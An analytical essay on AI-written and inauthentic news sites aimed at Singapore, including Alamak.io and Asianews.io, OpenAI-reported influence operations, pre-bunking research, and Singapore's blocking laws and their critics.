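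The number of AI-written sites has risen quickly. Ang and Leong's text gives NewsGuard's count as over 300, although the title of the page they cite, from August 2024, already put it above 1,000. By March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) had identified more than 3,000. According to The Decoder, the total had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Some of that increase may come from better detection, since NewsGuard now works with Pangram Labs, which makes software for recognising AI text. Many of the sites exist to earn advertising money, so the total is not a count of influence operations. People in Macedonia had the same motive in 2016, when they ran more than 100 websites about American politics without language models.

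### Borrowing real outlets instead

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 worked differently. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Russian operatives set up a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. The recruits, rather than AI, seem to have produced much of its published research, apparently without knowing about the Russian connection. The operatives used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake clip, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny the claim, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

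The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and pitched their work to real publications. About a dozen publications ran nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operation used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the messages to editors. It also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

OpenAI rated the impact of the Russian operation at 5 out of 6 and the Iranian one at 4, while most of the campaigns it tracks get a 1 or 2. OpenAI bases its view on limited evidence, since it sees only what its users do with its models. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found efforts to place stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI said the operations "closely resembled complex influence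 operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

The Iranian case supports Ang and Leong's warning that journalists and public figures may unwittingly amplify a planted story, because editors did something close to that. It gives less support to their concern about networks of invented newspapers. The Iranian operators didn't need such a network, since an article in a publication with real readers was more useful to them than the same article on a hundred sites without any.

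### Alamak.io and the S.U.R.E. test

Singapore's National Library Board teaches people to judge information with a checklist called S.U.R.E. (Source, Understand, Research, Evaluate). A reader asks who is behind a text, whether it consists of facts or opinions, what other sources say, and whether it is biased. Ang and Leong argue that an inauthentic local site can pass much of this test. If most of its articles are accurate reports that other outlets confirm, the source looks trustworthy and the content factual. Comparing sources may expose a false story, but only if the reader checks that particular story. A biased article also looks less suspicious among dozens of unbiased ones.

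They tried the test on four websites that covered Singapore news and lifestyle. The visitor figures are monthly estimates they took from the analytics company Similarweb in November 2023.

| Site | Visits in a month | Owner | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothership | 7.4 million | Bridgewater Holdings | Named |
| The Independent | 1.2 million | The Independent News & Media | Named |
| The Online Citizen | 212,100 | Terry Xu | Named |
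| Alamak.io | 2,700 | Not disclosed | Mostly not disclosed |

Alamak.io stood out because readers could not find out who owned it or who had written most of its articles. Its readership was tiny, and The Online Citizen drew almost 80 times as many visits despite having published its last article that September. The other three sites in the comparison are well-known outlets with declared owners, so it can't show how often the same test would make a harmless anonymous blog look suspicious. Ang and Leong acknowledge that anonymity alone does not make a site suspicious.

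"Alamak" is an expression of dismay in Singapore and Malaysia, and the name suggests a local publisher. But the site, which was created in March 2023, had an IP address apparently located in Jõhvi, Estonia. It shared that address with 5+1 Media, a Russian communications agency founded by graduates and teachers of the Russian foreign ministry's university. As with the Haixun sites, a shared address does not prove shared ownership, and innocent customers can easily appear in such a search. A language school in Singapore, for example, also used the same hosting infrastructure.

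Alamak.io's pages also contained tracking code from Yandex, the Russian search company. This kind of code counts visitors, so its presence shows that the operator used a Russian service to measure traffic. Ang and Leong took it as a sign that the site's pictures came from Yandex, but the code does not show where the pictures came from.

Much of the text may have come from AI. The detection program ZeroGPT gave four articles scores of 97% or 98%, including reports on Chinese coffee shops and on visa-free travel between Singapore and China. These scores are not conclusive, because detectors sometimes mistake formulaic human prose for machine writing. Even if they were right, they would show only that the articles were made with AI, which an honest publisher with no money for staff might also use.

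Ang and Leong list five articles with a named author, all by Nikolay Kudashev, then Russia's ambassador to Singapore. The articles covered subjects such as Russia's relations with Southeast Asia, and official Russian accounts on X shared them. Under the 2020 framework, signed articles like these are open information, so the site's most plainly political content was also its most transparent. The reason an apparently local lifestyle site was publishing them remained hidden.

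Alamak.io carried no advertising, which is perhaps the most puzzling detail. It therefore does not fit the pattern of sites that use AI to earn advertising money. It did not ask for subscriptions either, so somebody was paying to keep it online without any visible income, though a small site filled with AI text costs very little to run. Ang and Leong found no clear evidence that anyone was using it to manipulate opinion. They recommended watching it, particularly if it began to cover Singapore's politics.

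### The return as Asianews.io

On 22 October 2024, Singapore's authorities blocked Alamak.io and nine other websites. Asianews.io was created three days later. Leong and Ang (2025), in *Blocked but Not Gone*, concluded that the same operators probably ran both sites.

The two sites shared an IP address, which again proves little by itself. RSIS's *ANNEX* to the commentary shows that they also shared an identification number for Yandex Metrika, the service that counts visitors. This is much stronger evidence, because the number directs a site's visitor data to a particular account. An unrelated publisher would have no reason to use it, though it could have copied the number unknowingly along with the page code. Asianews.io had also republished articles from Alamak.io, including the ambassador's.

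The site's oldest article was dated 30 March 2023, about 19 months before the site existed. Leong and Ang call this a "dead giveaway" of inauthenticity. The date is good evidence that the site inherited an archive, but a legitimate newspaper that moves to a new address will also keep the original dates on its articles. Unlike this site, though, a legitimate newspaper would normally tell its readers about the move.

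Asianews.io focused less on Singapore and more on Southeast Asia as a whole. Leong and Ang found no content that appeared hostile to Singapore and no breach of Singapore law, but they did not know who owned the site.

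## What Leong recommends and how well it works

A site like Asianews.io is awkward for a government because it hides its owner but breaks no law. In their October 2024 report on the Haixun and SeaPRwire networks, Ang and Leong jointly recommended five measures against such sites.

### The five measures and their order

Ang and Leong first recommend pre-bunking, which means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation tactic before they encounter it. They want researchers and officials to expose inauthentic sites before anyone uses them in a hostile information campaign. They also want the public to learn that operators hide political articles among lifestyle and commercial ones. This would add to existing information literacy lessons, such as the S.U.R.E. checklist.

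The second measure is to use existing laws. The third is to name and fine the companies that run the networks, and to make social media platforms report influence operations and share data with researchers. Ang and Leong took much of this from a commentary by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The fourth is for businesses and newspapers to search for websites that imitate their names and warn the public about any they find.

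The last measure, combined action, is to use the others in sequence. The authorities should warn the public first, then use the law or sanctions once they have more evidence of malicious intent, because the legal criteria for acting before a campaign are hard to meet and sanctions may come too late. A warning needs less proof, since a researcher can show that a site hides its owner without knowing what the owner wants. Ang and Leong expect a later campaign to have far less effect on people who already know what the sites are.

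### Whether warnings work

Ang and Leong cite one study of pre-bunking, by Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and Thomas Nygren. About 5,000 people in four European countries played Bad News, an online game in which the player gains followers by spreading fake news. They rated manipulative posts as less reliable after playing. That is encouraging, but people who had become suspicious of everything would also rate those posts lower.

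In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier trials of Bad News and a similar game to look for this problem. They found that players had become more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling false items from true ones. But when Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants, they found that pre-bunking helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them more suspicious overall. Van der Linden, who helped develop the games, co-wrote the 2025 analysis, but the pooled data are still better evidence than a few trials of two games.

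These results may not apply to inauthentic news sites. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024) showed people a video about emotional manipulation and then tested them on headlines based on real true and false stories. The viewers got better at spotting emotional manipulation, but not at telling truth from falsehood, unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. An Alamak.io article about Chinese coffee shops contains no manipulation. Readers would need a warning about the site itself, which most pre-bunking experiments don't test.

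Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the benefits of pre-bunking faded as participants forgot what they had learned, and that reminders helped. So a warning from October 2024 would probably have needed repeating before the election of May 2025.

### The cost of scepticism

Leong and Ang call "healthy scepticism" essential in their commentary on Asianews.io, but it is hard to make people more sceptical of false claims alone. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in false claims but also made people doubt true ones.

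This can do more harm than good where most news is accurate. Suppose that 95 of every 100 articles a person reads are true. If suspicion leads that person to reject a tenth of everything, they will on average avoid half a false article and lose nine or ten true ones. Trust in major news outlets is high in Singapore, so there is a lot to lose. Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister* summarises a 2025 speech in which Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, cited figures showing that about three quarters of Singaporeans trusted The Straits Times and CNA.

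Better wording may avoid much of the damage. Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Hoes (2024) gave 3,919 Americans tips that encouraged scepticism of false news, trust in reliable news, or both. Each version helped people tell true news from false, and the mixed version worked best when three quarters of the news was true. Leong's advice would be safer if it told readers what to distrust and also which signs of reliability to look for, such as a named owner.

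The "Research" step of S.U.R.E. carries its own risk. In five experiments, Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched online to check a false article became more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. A network that publishes one story on a hundred sites could put such sources in the search results.

### Whether exposure gives a site readers

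Alamak.io had so few readers that a single newspaper report about it could easily have sent it more visitors than it already had. Those visitors would at least know that the site's owner was hidden, so their curiosity is less dangerous than it looks, although someone may still share an article later without mentioning that.

Publicity can also help the operators with their own clients. Thomas Rid, writing in Foreign Affairs in 2024, examined leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind the operation that copied The Guardian and Der Spiegel. The company had shown its clients Western reports exposing its work as proof of success. This is a reason to report how few people a site reaches, and to explain the tactic without repeating the site's articles. Exposing false outlets is still worthwhile, because journalists and editors need to know which ones to avoid quoting.

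### What the laws allow

The table simplifies the powers that Ang and Leong discuss, along with two laws on false content. POFMA is the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act.

| Law | What the authorities can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting Act | Order internet providers to block a site in the public interest | The block works only in Singapore |
| Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021 (FICA) | Block material published for a foreign principal, restrict social media accounts in advance, and demand information about who runs a site | No power to block a website before it publishes such material |
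| Online Criminal Harms Act | Order people, platforms and internet providers to remove or block content suspected of use in crime, such as scams | Does not cover a deceptive site that commits no crime |
| 2024 ban on deepfakes of candidates | Order the removal of realistic fakes of election candidates | Applies only during the election period |
| POFMA | Require a correction, or remove or block false statements of fact | Does not cover accurate articles from a hidden source |

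Ang and Leong found that FICA, which seems the obvious law to use, would not apply to a site with mostly harmless articles. In principle the minister can act before a foreign-backed campaign begins, but it is hard to prove that an unidentified person is preparing one. Ang and Leong suggested stronger powers to identify owners and, more cautiously, a lower threshold for using the Act. According to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to designate race-based entities under RHA to curb foreign interference threats* (2026), the minister Edwin Tong acknowledged the gap in February 2026, when the government was proposing to amend the Act.

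The ban on candidate deepfakes is narrower. Teo (2024) explained in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* that it covers online election advertising digitally made or altered to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The fake must be realistic enough for some members of the public to believe it. The ban applies whether the fake was made with AI or ordinary editing, and whether it is flattering or hostile. It does not cover cartoons, unrealistic memes or private messages. A social media company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to S$1 million.

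The ban would work well against the fake Slovak audio clip. The videos of Manoj Tiwari in Delhi also showed a politician giving speeches he never gave, but they would be harder to stop because officials rely mainly on the candidate to declare that a recording is false, and a candidate whose own party made it has little reason to do so. Candidates may also be tempted to disown genuine recordings (the "liar's dividend"), though one who knowingly makes a false declaration risks a fine of up to S$2,000 and the loss of the seat.

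The ban applies only during the election period, so other laws have to cover the rest of the time. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), summarising a student case study, described these laws as often strongest after the harm has surfaced.

### How the government used them in the 2025 election

Chelvan and Chan (2025), in *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025*, reported that the ban would first apply in the 2025 general election. The government based the orders it publicised during the campaign on an older rule, which forbids foreigners to publish election advertising. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Joint MHA-ELD Statement on Takedown of Foreign Online Election Advertising* (2025) lists posts by three people and does not mention deepfakes. One post expressed support for a candidate, and another accused Malay-Muslim members of parliament of failing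 their community.

The authorities left the suspected fake accounts to Meta. *MDDI's Response to PQ on Content Removal Requests* (2025) states that the Ministry of Digital Development and Information made no removal requests over inauthentic accounts. The ministry worked with Meta, which then acted against accounts that broke Meta's rules. The rule on foreign advertising is easier to apply when officials know who wrote a post, as they did with all three people they named.

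Teo said afterwards that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes. She gave some of the credit for limiting misinformation to members of the public who flagged suspicious content. Neither her account nor Soon's survey can show how much the ban contributed.

### The sixteen blocked sites

On 22 October 2024 the government blocked ten websites under the Broadcasting Act. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Ten Inauthentic Websites Blocked for Potential Threat* (2024), two had names close to those of legitimate Singapore-related sites. Seven more used words such as "Singapura" or "Lioncity" and carried the same content as a foreign newswire. The ministry said the tenth, Alamak.io, had published a commentary falsely accusing Singapore of letting other countries conduct biological warfare research there. Such a commentary would be stronger evidence of hostility than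 anything Ang and Leong had found on the site, but the ministry doesn't identify it.

The RSIS reports came out in the same month, but the ministry credited Mandiant and Citizen Lab with exposing the wider networks and did not mention RSIS. There is no evidence that Ang and Leong's work led to the blocks. The government also did not follow the order they proposed. It acted without waiting for the public to absorb a warning or for a campaign to begin, which it could do because the Broadcasting Act has a lower threshold for action than FICA. Because the government announced and blocked the sites at the same time, curious readers in Singapore could not easily visit them.

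Singapore blocked six more websites on 23 April 2026. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Six inauthentic websites blocked for potential threat* (2026) says that five of them were created on the same day in 2021, went dormant on the same day in June 2025 and came back eight days later with similar new features. This is good evidence of a single operator. Four had carried election news during the 2025 campaign, and most of these had been largely inactive until the election was called. Much of the Singapore material on the five sites came from real outlets, including CNA and Mothership. An operator might do this either to prepare to influence voters or to attract election traffic.

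The government was slower this time. The Online Citizen's *Singapore blocks six suspected foreign-linked websites posing as local news outlets* quotes the ministry as saying it needed time to investigate the sites, which it identified between 2024 and 2025. Few people in Singapore had seen them, and nobody had used them in a hostile campaign against the country. The delay was reasonable if that assessment was right, but it also left sites that became active for an election open for almost a year afterwards.

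### Whether blocking works

An apparent successor to Alamak.io went online within three days. Leong and Ang still think the 2024 action worked, because it seems to have stopped the people behind the ten sites from targeting Singapore directly. The new site did focus more on the rest of Southeast Asia, but this is evidence about one operator and only weak evidence about the other nine sites.

Users can also get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Factors That Affect the Blocking* (2024), Minister of State Sun Xueling said that people who did so acted at their own risk. Few readers are likely to bother for an obscure lifestyle site. A bigger weakness is that the site remains accessible abroad, where a foreign government could still quote it.

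Blocking is best seen as a way to make an operator start again. A new domain costs little and generative AI can quickly fill it with content, but it has no regular readers or established search ranking. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Number of Extremist Websites* (2024), the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, acknowledged the same limit for extremist sites. He said that Singapore had blocked more than 50 extremist domains but could not block all such content, because new sites constantly emerge.

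Other kinds of deceptive sites have kept appearing. CNA's *Website that falsely claimed to have MFA links blocked by Singapore police* (2026) reported one in August 2026. The next month, CNA's *Uptick in fake Singapore-based websites targeting people with access to sensitive information* (2026) reported Shanmugam's warning that such sites were increasing. Outsiders cannot tell how well the blocks are working overall because the government withholds the figures. Its reply in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Number of Foreign Online Influence Operations Detected in the Past Three Years* cites operational reasons.

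### Companies, sanctions and neighbours

Newspapers can search automatically for domain names that resemble their own, as banks already do to find scam sites. Ang and Leong show that this would have caught jakartapost.org, which imitates thejakartapost.com. It would have missed Alamak.io and Singaporeinfomap, which don't imitate another site's name. Publishers could also search for their own sentences on other sites, but AI paraphrasing makes copied articles harder to find.

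Sanctions require a known target, but Ang and Leong could not establish who owned SeaPRwire, so it is unclear whom a government would fine. Naming a company may achieve little by itself. Mandiant publicly linked Haixun to inauthentic sites in 2022, and Google was still acting against the firm's network in 2024. The proposal to make platforms share data is more promising, because it would help researchers learn whether anyone reads the articles.

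None of these measures gives Singapore power over a server or a company in another country. Ang and Faizal (2024), in *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations*, propose that the defence establishments of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) exchange more information about such operations, partly through an existing platform for sharing malware data. They also want more experienced countries to train the others. These proposals are not Leong's, and Ang and Faizal concede that defence ministries guard this kind of information closely.

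### The case against the laws

Aiden McIlvaney and Netina Tan argue in Open Forum's *Bots, buzzers and AI-driven campaigning* that vaguely worded laws against falsehoods can suppress dissent. They say Singapore's government has used POFMA against journalists and opposition politicians. Their article first appeared in East Asia Forum, an academic website that Leong has also written for and that Singapore blocked in January 2025.

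The block followed an article about Singapore's new prime minister. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Directs IMDA to Block Access to East Asia Forum* (2025), the site had ignored a correction order and three reminders. The government blocked the Malaysian news site MalaysiaNow that November, two days after ordering it to correct an article about the treatment of Pannir Selvam Pranthaman, a Malaysian convicted of drug trafficking in Singapore.

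The government replies, in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Directs IMDA To Block Access To MalaysiaNow For Non-compliance* (2025), that a correction order leaves the article in place beside the official facts, so readers can compare the two and judge for themselves. This is a fair defence of the order but a poor one of the block, which also cuts readers off from all the articles on the site that nobody has called false.

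The Online Citizen is a harder case for both the government's critics and its supporters. CNA's *2 websites set up by The Online Citizen to bypass POFMA restrictions* (2026) reported that the ministry would restrict an alternate site run by the outlet and another called Heidoh, citing "persistent communication of falsehoods". A publisher who repeatedly spreads falsehoods can still do harm when the articles are signed. But The Online Citizen has a named owner and named authors, so it is not an inauthentic news site of the kind Leong studies, and evidence about those sites cannot justify action against it.

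FICA attracted similar criticism before anyone had used it. Parliament passed it in 2021 by 75 votes to 11, and OODA Loop, a trade publication, reported concern about its wide scope and its limits on judicial review. In *Second Reading of Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill*, Faishal Ibrahim (2021) defended it as necessary because foreign actors were using digital technology to run hostile campaigns. Even if the law was necessary, that does not settle the critics' question of who should check its use.

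Ang and Leong recognise part of the problem, warning that a lower threshold could lead to action against innocent websites and that FICA would become less effective if the public thought the government could abuse it. They do not propose an independent check on the decision to block. Under the Broadcasting Act, the ministry investigates, a government agency issues the order, and no minimum level of reach or impact applies. When a member of parliament asked how the owner of a wrongly blocked site could appeal, Sun replied that a licensee could appeal to the minister, but did not say what an owner without a licence could do.
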